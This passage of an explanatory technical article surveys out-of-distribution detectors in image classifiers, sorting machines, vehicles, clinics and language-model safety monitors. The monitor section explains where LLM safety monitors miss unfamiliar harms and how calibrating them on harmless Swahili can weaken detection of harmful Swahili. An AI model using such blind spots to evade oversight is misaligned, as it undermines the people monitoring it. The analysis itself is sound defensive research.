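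A stricter test would change one factor at a time. Covering part of a known object with a plain patch removes familiar features while adding few new ones, and placing a foreign object beside a fully visible known one adds new features without removing any. If the hypothesis is right, the score should fall sharply with the patch and hardly at all with the foreign object.

### Looking for new features as well

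If detectors mostly respond to missing features, also measuring unfamiliar ones might reduce both kinds of error. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) argues that detectors that rely only on familiar features consistently miss anomalies when the pretrained network does not represent their new features well. It treats whatever the familiar features leave unexplained as a sign of novelty, and reports that including this sign in the score reduces missed anomalies.

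In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) argue that some of the information needed to detect new objects is present in the features but lost in the logits. Training gives a small weight to any feature that does not help to identify a known class. If a new object activates such a feature with a strength of 8 and the weight is 0.01, the feature adds only 0.08 to the logit. Their score therefore uses the features both before and after multiplication by the weights. They report that the method significantly outperformed earlier ones on several types of network, and that the improvement required both sets of features.

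Such a score could in principle distinguish a dog in deep shadow, which shows few features of any kind, from a new object, which shows few familiar features but many unfamiliar ones. It would probably help less with a dog behind a fence, because the fence adds unfamiliar features. The network must also have learned features that set the new object apart. The three-class network that confused dogs with cats had not learned such features.

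Rejecting a partly hidden known object is an error, even in failure detection, if the classifier can still identify it from the visible part. A designer can measure how often this happens by covering more and more of each known object and recording the classifier's accuracy and the detector's rejections at each step.

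## Unfamiliar but harmless text

A text can be unusual in form but ordinary in content, such as a harmless question in Swahili when nearly all the training data are in English. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) measured how often OOD detectors in a safety monitor flag such text.

A safety monitor flags conversations between users and a language model that look harmful. It usually relies on a safety classifier, a network trained on examples of safe and unsafe conversations. The classifier can miss kinds of harm that its training data lacked, and an OOD detector might catch some of these because they are unfamiliar. Commercial classifiers have trained on so many kinds of harm that a new kind is hard to find, so Feng and colleagues trained their own on about 85,000 conversations and tested it on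 seven kinds of harm that they had left out. They also machine-translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili.

### Distance from safe conversations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a feature vector for each one. Feng and colleagues represent a conversation by the last layer's vector for its last token. In these models, each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last vector can reflect the whole conversation. Feng and colleagues compute the average and covariance of the last-token vectors over the safe training conversations, and then the Mahalanobis distance $d(x)$ of each new conversation $x$ from that average. The safe conversations have no class labels within them, so there is one average instead of one per class.

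The distance can reflect a change in a feature that the classifier doesn't use. Suppose the classifier uses only the first of two features to separate safe conversations from unsafe ones, and the second has a standard deviation of 0.1 among safe conversations. If a new conversation has an ordinary first feature but a second feature 1 unit from the average, the classifier labels it safe, but its distance is at least 10.

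The vectors come from the safety classifier, which, like the image classifiers Li and colleagues describe, may not learn features that do not help with its own task. In one of the larger classifiers, conversations similar to the training data lay mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe. In relative terms, the distance helped more with kinds of harm far from this line than with those along it.

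The monitor adds the two scores, with higher values meaning more suspicious:

$$S(x) = S_{\text{classifier}}(x) + \lambda\, d(x)$$

Feng and colleagues chose the largest weight $\lambda$ that did not reduce the share of familiar harmful conversations the monitor caught. They set the threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. Because the scores are added, a large enough distance triggers an alarm even if the classifier rates the conversation as very likely safe.

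### Nearly all the harmless Swahili

The table gives results for monitors based on Gemma 2 9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the text, averaged over its tokens. Stated uncertainty is a language model's estimate of how certain it is about whether the conversation is acceptable.

| Monitor | Unfamiliar harmful conversations flagged (%) | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged (%) |
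|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 38.8 | 0.0 |
| Classifier and stated uncertainty | 41.2 | 1.1 |
| Classifier and perplexity | 43.1 | 10.9 |
| Classifier and Mahalanobis | 44.8 | 98.4 |
| Classifier and Mahalanobis, with 20 Swahili samples | 44.8 | 7.6 |

The Mahalanobis distance caught 6 percentage points more of the harmful conversations, but the monitor flagged 492 of the 500 harmless Swahili conversations. Even the best combination of detectors missed more than half of the harmful conversations.

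Flagging safe Swahili conversations is correct as a judgement about familiarity, because the safe training conversations contained almost no Swahili, but it is an error for a monitor meant to find harm. Translating a safe conversation changes its form but not its "safe" label, so this is a covariate shift.

The 1% false-alarm rate on familiar conversations does not reveal this. Suppose a service handles 100,000 harmless conversations a day, of which 1,000 are in Swahili. The monitor flags 984 of the Swahili conversations and about 990 of the others, so Swahili conversations make up 1% of the total but produce about half of the false alarms. As with rare groups in image data, the overall rate does not show how heavily false alarms fall on a small group of users.

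Perplexity gave most of the same benefit with far fewer alarms on Swahili, perhaps because Gemma's original training data already included Swahili. An ensemble of five classifiers did not help because its members' outputs were very similar. It caught 37.1% of the harmful conversations, slightly fewer than a single classifier.

Feng and colleagues think catching catastrophic failures justifies the extra alarms. In another family of models, a classifier with 1.5 billion parameters combined with the perplexity and Mahalanobis detectors caught 36.7% of the harmful conversations, about as many as a classifier with 32 billion parameters caught alone (36.0%).

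### Why 20 samples are enough

Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data reduced its alarm rate on Swahili from 98.4% to 7.6%. Feng and colleagues do not explain why so few were enough, but the formula for the distance suggests a reason.

Suppose the safe conversations have standard deviation $\sigma$ along some direction in the feature space, and Swahili conversations lie a distance $a$ from the average in that direction. If Swahili then makes up a small share $p$ of the reference data, the variance along the direction rises from $\sigma^2$ to about $\sigma^2 + p\,a^2$. The squared Mahalanobis distance of another Swahili conversation along this direction becomes

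$$d^2 \approx \frac{a^2}{\sigma^2 + p\,a^2} \le \frac{1}{p}$$

With $m$ samples among $n$ conversations, it therefore cannot exceed about $n/m$, however far away Swahili lies. The samples have this effect by increasing the variance, which depends on the square of $a$, so a few very distant points can increase it a lot while barely moving the average.

For example, suppose there are 40,000 reference conversations, with $\sigma = 1$ and $a = 200$. Feng and colleagues report that distances typically range from 50 to 100, so we assume that all the other directions together contribute a distance of 60. A Swahili conversation then has a total distance of $\sqrt{200^2 + 60^2} \approx 209$, far outside the usual range. With 20 Swahili samples, $p$ is 0.05%, the squared distance along the Swahili direction falls from 40,000 to about 1,900, and the total distance falls to about 74. A single sample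 would reduce the total distance only to about 154.

If $a$ were 10 instead, the 20 samples would hardly change the distance, but they would be unnecessary because the total would already be only about 61.

The calculation assumes that Swahili conversations all differ from the reference data in roughly the same direction. This is plausible because they share a language even when their topics differ. Twenty unusual conversations that each differed in a different direction would not make another unusual conversation look familiar.

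### What the operator has to do

The operator can fix this by adding the new vectors, recomputing the average and covariance, and rechecking the threshold, without retraining the language model or the classifier. Confirming that the samples are harmless is harder, because it requires someone who can read Swahili or a reliable translation. The operator must also notice that the alarms have a common cause, and repeat the work for every new language or format. Until that work is done, the monitor flags nearly everything users write in the new language or format.

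Even after the fix, the alarm rate on Swahili was more than seven times the 1% rate on familiar conversations. The fix also makes the detector less sensitive to harmful Swahili, because the larger variance applies to any conversation that differs in the same direction. The safety classifier then has to catch the harm, but its training data contained almost no Swahili. It raised no alarms on harmless Swahili, but it might miss harmful Swahili too. The unchanged 44.8% doesn't show whether it does, because the benchmark has no separate set of harmful Swahili conversations.

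### Treating safety as familiarity

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) argues that a monitor should learn only what safe text looks like and treat any large deviation as a possible threat. The method uses three language models to convert each text into vectors, one per model. For each model, it computes four measures of how the text's vector lies among those of its neighbours, including safe reference texts. It then flags texts whose 12 measures are unusual for safe text.

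Ganguly and colleagues report that a version of the method with only safe English reference texts works consistently across more than 14 languages. On one collection of harmful text, its AUROC ranged from 97.7% to 98.2% across languages. This need not contradict the Swahili result, because the two tests measure different things. Ganguly and colleagues took the harmful texts from each benchmark and the safe ones from held-out parts of their own safe collection. If those safe texts are in English, like the reference texts, the Japanese test compares harmful Japanese with harmless English. A detector that rejected every Japanese sentence would then get a perfect score. A test with harmless Japanese would show whether the method wrongly rejects it.

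The monitor's results within English also vary with how unusual the harmful text is. Its FPR95, the share of safe prompts it flags when it catches 95% of harmful ones, was 2.0% on a collection of offensive language and 78.5% on BeaverTails, another collection of harmful text. Each figure is from the better of the monitor's two versions on that collection. A plausible reason for the second figure is that harmful requests can use ordinary words and grammar, so their form does little to distinguish them from safe ones.

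Harmless text can also resemble harmful text. OR-Bench tests whether monitors reject safe prompts that are easy to mistake for harmful ones. The false-positive rate on this benchmark was 22.2% for the best version of the proposed detector and at least 68% for the older OOD scores tested. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, had a rate of 14.8%. It was trained on both safe and unsafe text, which may help when the two differ little in form.

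### The same task from another source

Text detectors also accept inputs that a benchmark counts as OOD. Li and colleagues tested four confidence scores, including MSP and the energy score, on BART, a language model trained on Multi-NLI to classify sentence pairs. For each pair, the model decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. It labelled 96.3% of the Multi-NLI test pairs correctly.

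The OOD pairs came from two other datasets, SNLI and QNLI. At the threshold that accepts 95% of Multi-NLI pairs, the detectors accepted at least 95% of SNLI pairs, so their scores did no better there than random ones. The figure for QNLI is more than 92% in the paper's main text but 83% to 88% in its detailed results.

SNLI has the same task and three labels as Multi-NLI, but it uses image captions, while Multi-NLI covers many genres, including fiction and conversation transcripts. The premise "A man is playing a guitar on a stage" implies the hypothesis "A man is playing an instrument" whether or not the premise is a caption, so a classifier that has learned the task can be confident about the pair. A detector of new classes is right to accept such a pair, just as it is right to accept a known object included in an OOD image set by mistake. In failure detection, accepting the pair is an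 error only if the classifier labels it wrongly.

A change of source can still make a model fail. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) studies a model trained to summarise BBC news articles, and cites an earlier finding that such a model often responds to a CNN article with "All images are copyrighted" instead of a summary. The task is the same, but the model fails, so a detector should reject these articles under the failure definition.

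The usual Mahalanobis score accepted most of the texts from other sources. The table gives the percentage it missed at the 95% threshold, along with the results for AP-OOD, Hofmann and colleagues' own method.

| OOD texts | Mahalanobis | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 92.2 | 12.9 |
| Articles from 38 news publications | 64.0 | 5.8 |
| Reddit posts | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Casual dialogues | 0.2 | 0.0 |

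Hofmann and colleagues attribute many of the misses to averaging. This version of the Mahalanobis score first averages the vectors of all the tokens in a text, which can erase differences between texts. Suppose every familiar text has two tokens with vectors near $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and every foreign text has two with vectors near $(-1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. Both averages are close to $(0,0)$, so no score based on the average can separate the familiar texts from the foreign ones.

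AP-OOD replaces the plain average of the token vectors $z_s$ with weighted ones:

$$\bar{z} = \sum_s a_s z_s, \qquad a_s = \frac{e^{\beta w^\top z_s}}{\sum_{r} e^{\beta w^\top z_r}}$$

Training on familiar texts sets several directions $w$, and $\beta$ controls how much more weight goes to tokens that point in each direction. With $\beta = 0$, all tokens have equal weight, which gives the plain average. With $\beta = 1$ and $w = (1,1)$, the first token of the familiar text in the example gets 98% of the weight, and $w^\top \bar{z}$ is about 1.9. For the foreign text, $w^\top \bar{z}$ is 0, so the two texts are now easy to separate.

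Averaging also hurt performance in Feng and colleagues' tests. When they averaged the classifier's token vectors instead of using the last one, the monitor caught 39.3% of the harmful conversations, barely more than the classifier alone.

Detectors with better pooling can still miss most unfamiliar texts. For a model that translates English into French, AP-OOD had the lowest average miss rate of the methods tested, but missed 70.4% of texts from eight other collections. It missed 26% of information technology texts and 88% of legal texts.

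### A different task in a familiar form

QNLI differs from Multi-NLI in both source and task. It adapts a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles. Each example pairs a question with a sentence, and the task is to decide whether the sentence contains the answer. For instance, "The treaty was signed in Paris in 1763" answers "Where was the treaty signed?" but not "Who signed the treaty?"

The Multi-NLI classifier can confidently assign one of its three labels to a question and a sentence, which resemble the pairs of short texts it usually receives. But a question makes no claim that a sentence could imply or contradict, so the label does not show whether the sentence contains the answer. A detector that accepts the pair has genuinely missed an OOD input, even though the pair looks more like the training data than a harmless conversation in Swahili does. A detector makes the same kind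 of error when it accepts a photograph of a new animal that resembles a known one.

Confidence scores cannot detect a change of task if the classifier remains confident. In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) adapt OOD scores to find false statements in a language model's own output. They treat the choice of each next token as a classification and report strong results on reasoning tasks. Such a score is meant to detect wrong answers, so it would not help detect a correct answer to a question outside the intended task.

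When the operator knows which other tasks might arrive, a simple rule can work better than a general detector. A check for question marks would probably catch most QNLI pairs, but also wrongly flag some of the conversations in Multi-NLI.

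## What the failures mean for putting a detector into service

Suppose a service receives 100,000 inputs a day, 100 of them OOD, and its operator sets the threshold to accept 95% of ID inputs. The detector then rejects 5% of the 99,900 ID inputs, or 4,995 false alarms a day. If its FPR95 is 17%, about the best result for EVA02-L on the NINCO photographs, it catches 83 of the OOD inputs, and 1.6% of its 5,078 alarms are correct. If its FPR95 is 65%, the best result for the same network on look-alikes from ImageNet, it catches 35, and 0.7% of its alarms are correct.

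More generally, let $\pi$ be the share of inputs that are OOD, $m$ the share of those that the detector misses, and $\alpha$ its false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m) + (1-\pi)\,\alpha}$$

Even if the detector missed no OOD inputs ($m = 0$), only 2.0% of its alarms would be correct at this threshold, because ID inputs outnumber OOD inputs by 999 to 1. For half of the alarms to be correct when the detector catches 83% of OOD inputs, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.08%.

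The detector can still be useful. A person who reviewed its 5,078 daily alarms would find 83 OOD inputs, compared with about 5 in the same number of inputs chosen at random. OOD inputs are also rarer among the inputs that the detector accepts, about 1 in 5,600 instead of 1 in 1,000. But at 30 seconds per alarm, the reviews take 42 hours a day, more than five people can do in eight-hour shifts.

### Choosing the threshold

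Accepting 99% of ID inputs instead of 95% cuts false alarms from 4,995 to 999 a day, but the detector then misses more OOD inputs. Krumpl and colleagues argue that rejecting 5% of good items is typically unacceptable in industry because each false alarm wastes a usable product, so they measured misses at both thresholds. The table gives the percentage of OOD inputs missed, averaged over their four sorting tasks and two kinds of network. OpenMax estimates a probability for "unknown" alongside the known classes.

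| Detector | Other foods, 95% threshold | Other foods, 99% threshold | Non-food, 95% threshold | Non-food, 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 35.7 | 54.6 | 19.8 | 36.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | 43.8 | 65.5 | 33.6 | 57.9 |
| OpenMax | 44.1 | 80.2 | 36.4 | 80.3 |
| ViM | 45.4 | 66.8 | 32.4 | 56.6 |
| MSP | 68.8 | 87.8 | 60.7 | 82.5 |

The ranking of detectors also depends on the threshold. On images of other foods, OpenMax had the third-lowest miss rate of the 22 detectors at the 95% threshold but only the thirteenth-lowest at 99%. Its AUROC on these images was the second highest, so an engineer who needed the stricter limit on false alarms could not have predicted the drop in rank from AUROC or FPR95.

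The better threshold depends on the costs of the two errors. If a missed OOD input costs $c_{\text{miss}}$ and a false alarm costs $c_{\text{FA}}$, the expected cost of $N$ inputs is

$$C = N\left[\pi\, m\, c_{\text{miss}} + (1-\pi)\,\alpha\, c_{\text{FA}}\right]$$

With GRAM's figures for other foods and the example's 100 OOD inputs, moving from the 95% threshold to the 99% threshold avoids 3,996 false alarms and adds 19 misses. The 95% threshold is worth keeping only if a miss does more harm than about 210 false alarms. If OOD inputs were ten times as common, the break-even point would fall to about 21 false alarms per miss. An operator therefore needs a rough estimate of how often OOD inputs arrive to choose the threshold well.

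A strict threshold also takes more data to set. With 1,000 ID inputs, a threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate is set by only ten of them, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 1.6%. With 10,000 inputs, the margin shrinks to about 0.2 percentage points either way. Krumpl and colleagues note that measuring misses at the 99% threshold also takes a large test set. Their almond task has about 2,700 ID test images, so only about 27 lie beyond that threshold.

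### Detectors that win on one collection and fail on another

Published rankings are a weak guide to which score an operator should use. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) compares seven zero-shot detectors, which use a ready-made vision-language model and the names of the known classes without training a classifier. All seven used CLIP, and each of 17 image collections served in turn as the ID data.

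The table shows the percentage of OOD images missed at the 95% threshold for five of the detectors. Max-Logit scores an image by its highest similarity to any class name. MCM applies softmax to the similarities and takes the highest probability. GL-MCM adds a similar measure for separate regions of the image. NegLabel is the negative-label method with names from WordNet. The averages leave out one collection of textures because some of its images were also in the OOD data.

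| Detector | ImageNet | Bird species | Satellite images | CIFAR-100 | Handwritten digits | Average of 16 | Worst of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-Logit | 75 | 2 | 61 | 65 | 24 | 51.3 | 100 |
| MCM | 61 | 23 | 98 | 83 | 32 | 55.8 | 98 |
| GL-MCM | 51 | 47 | 88 | 68 | 32 | 52.4 | 96 |
| Mahalanobis | 96 | 2 | 0 | 39 | 0 | 34.9 | 96 |
| NegLabel | 47 | 2 | 38 | 89 | 70 | 36.5 | 89 |

Mahalanobis misses the fewest OOD images on average, but it misses 96% of them when ImageNet is the ID data. NegLabel has the lowest worst-case miss rate, at a still high 89%. Mahalanobis ranks ahead of NegLabel on average only because of one collection, the handwritten digits. Without it, NegLabel would average 34.3% and Mahalanobis 37.3%.

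De la Jara and colleagues explain many of the reversals with two signals in CLIP's similarities $\ell_c$ between an image and each class name $c$. The level is the highest similarity, $\max_c \ell_c$. The sharpness is the amount by which the highest similarity exceeds the average, $\max_c \ell_c - \text{mean}_c\, \ell_c$. Suppose one image has a similarity of 0.30 with its best class and 0.20 with every other class, and a second image has 0.24 and 0.14. The sharpness is the same for both, so MCM, which uses softmax, gives them the same score. Max-Logit uses the level, so it gives the second image a lower score.

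For the bird species, the level of the similarity scores separates ID from OOD images almost perfectly, but MCM discards it. For ImageNet, the sharpness of the match to one class name is more informative than the level, so MCM does better than Max-Logit. Satellite images do not match any of their own class names sharply, so MCM does slightly worse than random scoring on them.

How well NegLabel works depends on whether its word list suits the task. De la Jara and colleagues found that the words it chose for other ID collections overlapped by about 90% or more with those it chose for ImageNet. Compared with MCM, NegLabel reduced misses by about 13 points on ImageNet but increased them by about 7 points on CIFAR-100 and 38 on the digits.

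Changing the vision-language model can also change which detector works best. In a repeat of the comparison with two other models, the best of the five detectors that use neither a word list nor fitted statistics changed in 7 of 13 cases. An engineer who upgrades the model therefore has to test the detector again, even if the classes and the camera stay the same.

Some of the low miss rates come from easy tests. For most of the collections, the OOD images were photographs from the benchmarks made for ImageNet. Mahalanobis missed none of them when the ID data were satellite images, but ordinary photographs look nothing like satellite images, so the result is little evidence that it would detect a new type of land cover. De la Jara and colleagues also did not remove OOD photographs that showed a known class of the other collections, so some apparent misses may be correct acceptances.

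Their own remedy is a guard that can be added to any of the detectors. It converts the detector's score, the level and the sharpness into percentiles among ID images, $U_B$, $U_L$ and $U_S$, and keeps the lowest:

$$G(x) = \min\{U_B(x),\, U_L(x),\, U_S(x)\}$$

An image must then look ordinary by all three measures to pass. On five standard tasks, the guard reduced MCM's average miss rate from 42.6% to 30.5%. It also narrowed the gap between the best and worst of five detectors from 29.9 to 3.3 points, so the initial choice of detector mattered much less. But when MCM was used with three vision-language models, adding the guard increased misses in 5 of the 15 pairings of model and task, so the combination still needs to be tested.

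### What to test on site

An operator has to measure both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate with the model, classes and camera that the service will use. Measuring the miss rate requires samples of the foreign inputs that could plausibly arrive. For an almond sorter, that means running actual wood pellets, glass and peanuts through the machine. The samples should also include inputs caused by faults, such as a black frame from a covered lens. Measuring the false-alarm rate requires ID inputs captured under everyday conditions, including rare classes and partly hidden objects.

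A small sample can expose a bad detector. With 50 foreign samples of one kind, the margin of error is about 10 points around a miss rate of 17% and 13 points around one of 65%, so the operator can easily tell these two apart. Showing that a detector is very good takes more. If it misses none of $n$ samples, the highest miss rate $m$ that remains plausible at the 95% confidence level satisfies

$$(1-m)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

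If a detector misses none of 50 samples, its true miss rate could still be about 6%. Ruling out a miss rate of 1% takes about 300 samples without a miss. The operator needs this many samples of each dangerous kind, because a detector that rarely misses glass may still often miss wood.

Someone should also check the OOD samples for objects from the known classes. De la Jara and colleagues found the same photograph of an igloo in ImageNet's validation set and in Places, which is often used as OOD data for ImageNet.

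The classifier also needs testing. In experiments by De la Jara and colleagues, CLIP labelled only 38.4% of the handwritten digits correctly. A detector that rejected every out-of-distribution image would still let through thousands of digits that CLIP had mislabelled.

### Counting the errors that the detector prevents

Guérin and colleagues favour judging a detector on failure detection, meaning how many of the classifier's errors it stops. To test whether good OOD detection is enough, they used the test images' known labels to simulate a perfect OOD detector for 27 OOD sets and two kinds of network. In the tests with new classes, the perfect detector let through more than 7% of the classifier's errors in the median case, all of them on ID images. It let through more when the OOD images were known objects with altered brightness or blur, and it also rejected many of these altered images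 that the classifier had labelled correctly.

The 7% figure comes from test sets with thousands of OOD images, and the problem is much larger when OOD inputs are rare. Suppose the classifier in the service with 100,000 inputs a day mislabels 10% of ID inputs. It then makes 9,990 errors on ID inputs and another 100 on OOD inputs. A perfect OOD detector would stop only those 100, about 1% of the errors.

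Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors, and the ranking depended on which errors they counted. One of the six, Outside-the-Box, accepts an input only if its features lie within the range seen in training. It caught the largest share of the classifier's errors but did not stand out in the same way when they measured OOD detection.

Guérin and colleagues found a simple improvement for this method. Even after training, the classifier still mislabels a few of its training images, 127 out of 50,000 for one CIFAR-10 network. The features of these images are often outliers and stretch the range that the detector accepts. When the researchers left these images out of the detector's reference data, the average share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%, while the share of alarms that were correct stayed at about 68%. The change takes almost no extra work, since the training labels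 already exist.

Judging a detector only by its number of errors ignores how much harm each error can do. A sorting machine makes an error when it confuses two grades of almond or accepts a shard of glass, but only the glass can injure someone. Krumpl and colleagues stress the danger of letting contaminants through. An error count can also leave out the fact that a new class has appeared. An unfamiliar skin disease or a new contaminant in a delivery may require the operator to change the list of classes or call the supplier, whatever label the classifier gave it.

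The two positions are compatible if the operator weights the errors. Suppose that detector A stops 83 foreign objects and 200 wrong labels a day, and detector B stops 60 foreign objects and 500 wrong labels, with the same number of false alarms. B stops 560 errors and A only 283. But if one foreign object does as much harm as $w$ wrong labels, A prevents more harm when

$$83w + 200 > 60w + 500$$

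which holds if $w$ is greater than about 13. For two similar breeds of dog and an unknown third one, $w$ may be close to 1. For almonds and glass it is probably far above 13, so the operator should choose A.

### Errors from other parts of the system

An out-of-distribution detector often receives its inputs from another component and inherits that component's errors. In *SAM3-O2D2*, Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt (2026) studied a system in which an object detection network draws a box around each object it finds and labels it. Their method then checks each label with SAM3, a large general model that can search an image for anything a user names. If the object detector labels an elephant "cow", SAM3 searches the image for cows, and the method accepts the label only if SAM3 finds one in roughly the same place with enough confidence.

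The method measures whether two boxes $b$ and $b'$ are in the same place by their overlap:

$$\text{IoU}(b, b') = \frac{\text{area of } b \cap b'}{\text{area of } b \cup b'}$$

Görnhardt and colleagues require an overlap of at least 0.2. With everyday objects from Pascal-VOC as ID data and other objects from COCO as OOD data, the method missed 6.6% of the OOD objects at the 95% threshold.

At this threshold, the method rejected 5.00% of ID predictions. Most of these rejections (4.73 percentage points) were due to object detector errors, either a wrong label or a box drawn where there was no object. In the remaining 0.27 points, SAM3 failed to confirm a real, correctly labelled object, such as an armchair that it did not recognise as a "chair". Improving SAM3 could therefore remove very few of these false alarms.

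Most of these rejections are also useful, because they stop wrong predictions. They count as false alarms only because the test treats every prediction on an ID image as ID. If the test excluded the object detector's mistakes, the operator could tighten the check until it rejected 5% of the real objects, and the check would probably miss fewer foreign ones.

The 6.6% does not include misses caused by the object detector, because SAM3 only checks objects that already have a box. In 37% to 76% of the foreign test images, depending on the data, the object detector found nothing, so the check never ran. If a car's object detector overlooks an elephant on the road, even a perfect check of its labels does not help. To measure how often the whole system misses foreign objects, an engineer has to count all of them, including those without a box.

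The standard test also uses separate images for known and foreign objects, but both can appear together on a street. When Görnhardt and colleagues tested images containing both, the miss rate at the 95% threshold rose to 16.2%. Without the requirement that the boxes overlap, it rose to 20.6%, because a real cow anywhere in the image could then count as confirmation for an elephant mislabelled as a cow. Dropping the requirement had reduced the miss rate in the standard test, so an engineer who tuned the method on that test would have chosen the worse setting for the street.

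The method's miss rate also rose as foreign objects got smaller, from 3.7% for large ones to 14.5% for medium ones and 21.7% for small ones. It was 10.8% in low light and 6.5% in brighter conditions. Distant hazards look small in road scenes, so a driver-assistance system would be most likely to miss a hazard when there is the most time to brake.

### Detection over time

If a vehicle's camera produces 30 images a second and the detector has a false-alarm rate of 5%, it raises an average of 1.5 false alarms every second. An engineer could require three alarms in a row before the vehicle responds, but successive images are nearly identical, so a tree trunk that causes one false alarm is likely to cause the next two as well. The chance of three false alarms in a row would be $0.05^3$, or about 0.01%, only if errors in successive images were independent. Waiting for more images also delays the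 response to a real hazard.

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) measure this delay along with misses and false alarms. They tested eight detectors on a simulated spacecraft that an AI agent had learned to land, and introduced nine kinds of fault. A normal landing also changes from moment to moment, so they compared each detector's scores after a fault with its scores from fault-free flights at the same time step. Otherwise, a detector that gave higher scores near the ground might seem to detect faults that occur late in the flight.

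One of their detectors adds up small deviations over time. If $e_t$ is the deviation at step $t$, $\nu$ its normal average and $k$ a small allowance, the running total is

$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + e_t - \nu - k)$$

Suppose the normal average is 0, the allowance is 0.5, and a fault raises the deviation to 1.5. The total then grows by 1 at each step, and a threshold of 8 produces an alarm after eight steps. A threshold of 4 would halve the delay, but random fluctuations would cause more false alarms.

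Several detectors reliably found disturbed sensor readings and sudden changes of operating conditions. Readings that arrived late were hard to detect, even in the comparison at matching time steps. A late reading is an ordinary reading and looks wrong only in relation to the craft's recent movements. A detector that scores each image separately would probably have the same difficulty with a delayed video feed. The results come from one simulated task, so they do not give error rates for real vehicles.

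### Rejected photographs in eye clinics

The burden of rejections is easier to see where people have to deal with them. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses in 11 Thai clinics that used a Google system to screen photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. The system rejected photographs whose quality it rated too low. Because it checked image quality, not whether a photograph was OOD, its rejection rate is not a false-alarm rate in the sense used here. But an operator who rejects an input as OOD has the same practical problem of how to handle the rejected case.

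Google's AI for detecting diabetic blindness rejected more than a fifth of the photographs in real-life tests, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. Its developers had trained it on high-resolution images, but nurses often had to photograph dozens of patients quickly in poor light. Clinics told patients with rejected photographs to come back, which could mean another day off work or a difficult journey. Each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, which limited how many patients a clinic could screen in a day.

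Beede and colleagues report that clinics with few resources could not always take photographs that met the system's quality thresholds. A laboratory test on good photographs would not have revealed this problem. An OOD detector could easily cause the same problem by rejecting dim or blurred photographs.

Rejection rates can also differ between sites in the same country. MDedge reported on an eye-screening study in which 42.5% of the retinal photographs from primary care were too poor to grade, compared with 14.5% from specialty clinics. Medical assistants took the photographs in primary care, while the specialty clinics used a trained photographer. These rates again concern image quality, but an engineer who set an OOD threshold with photographs from the specialty clinics should expect more false alarms in primary care. Training the assistants might reduce those alarms more than changing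 the detector would.

Studies of deployed systems can leave out the patients who would test a detector most. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* describes a later study at nine primary care sites in Thailand. It excluded patients if staff could not photograph both eyes or if they had other eye diseases that required a specialist. These exclusions may be sensible for measuring how well the system finds diabetic eye disease, but they mean the study's accuracy cannot show how an OOD detector would handle either group. Other eye diseases are new classes that the detector should catch, and eyes that are hard to photograph are a likely source of rejections.

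Official approval does not settle these questions either. The system in the first Thai study had the European CE mark, which covered its use in Thailand, but it rejected many photographs there. The European Union's AI Act sets no numerical limit on missed OOD inputs or false alarms. Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, providers will have to state a system's accuracy in its instructions, make the system resilient to faults, and enable people to override or stop it. The Act lists backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve this resilience. The operator still has to decide how many rejections those plans can handle.

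### Reviewing inputs and updating the detector

Reviewing rejected inputs corrects individual false alarms and shows which classes they come from. If reviewers find that $R_k$ rejected inputs belong to class $k$, and the system accepts $A_k$ inputs with that label, the operator can estimate the class's false-alarm rate as

$$\text{FA}_k \approx \frac{R_k}{R_k + A_k}$$

The estimate depends on accurate labels for the accepted inputs, so reviewers should check some of those too. If the rate is high, the operator can collect more examples of the class, or deliberately send its inputs to a person if the classifier handles them badly. Both options take labour, and collecting enough examples of a rare disease may take months.

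To find the inputs a detector missed, someone has to review inputs it accepted. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes an English evaluation of automated retinal screening in which people assessed every case where the software found disease and a random 10% of the rest. Sampling works less well when misses are very rare. In the opening example, which had 17 misses among 94,922 accepted inputs, reviewing a 10% sample would add about 9,500 reviews a day and find fewer than two misses on average.

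A cheaper way to check a detector in service is to add known foreign inputs to the stream and count how many it catches. An operator could drop 50 marked wood pellets into an almond sorter every week, provided someone removes the missed ones before they reach customers. This measures the miss rate only for the contaminants the operator thought to include. Reviewing accepted inputs with scores close to the threshold may reveal other contaminants, but not those the detector accepts with high confidence.

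An operator can also use the total number of alarms to detect a change in the inputs, without knowing which individual alarms are right. In the example, the daily total would average 5,078, with a standard deviation of about 70 if the inputs were independent. Real services vary more from day to day, but a jump to 7,000 would almost certainly mean that something had changed, such as a new product or a dirty lens. Guérin and colleagues similarly suggest that the rate of OOD inputs over a period can reveal a drop in the classifier's performance.

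If the change is harmless, the operator can add examples of it to the detector's reference data, as in the Swahili case. The operator should then repeat the tests with known foreign inputs to see whether the detector has become less sensitive. Adding all accepted inputs automatically would be risky, because any foreign inputs the detector missed would then count as familiar.

### When there are more alarms than reviewers

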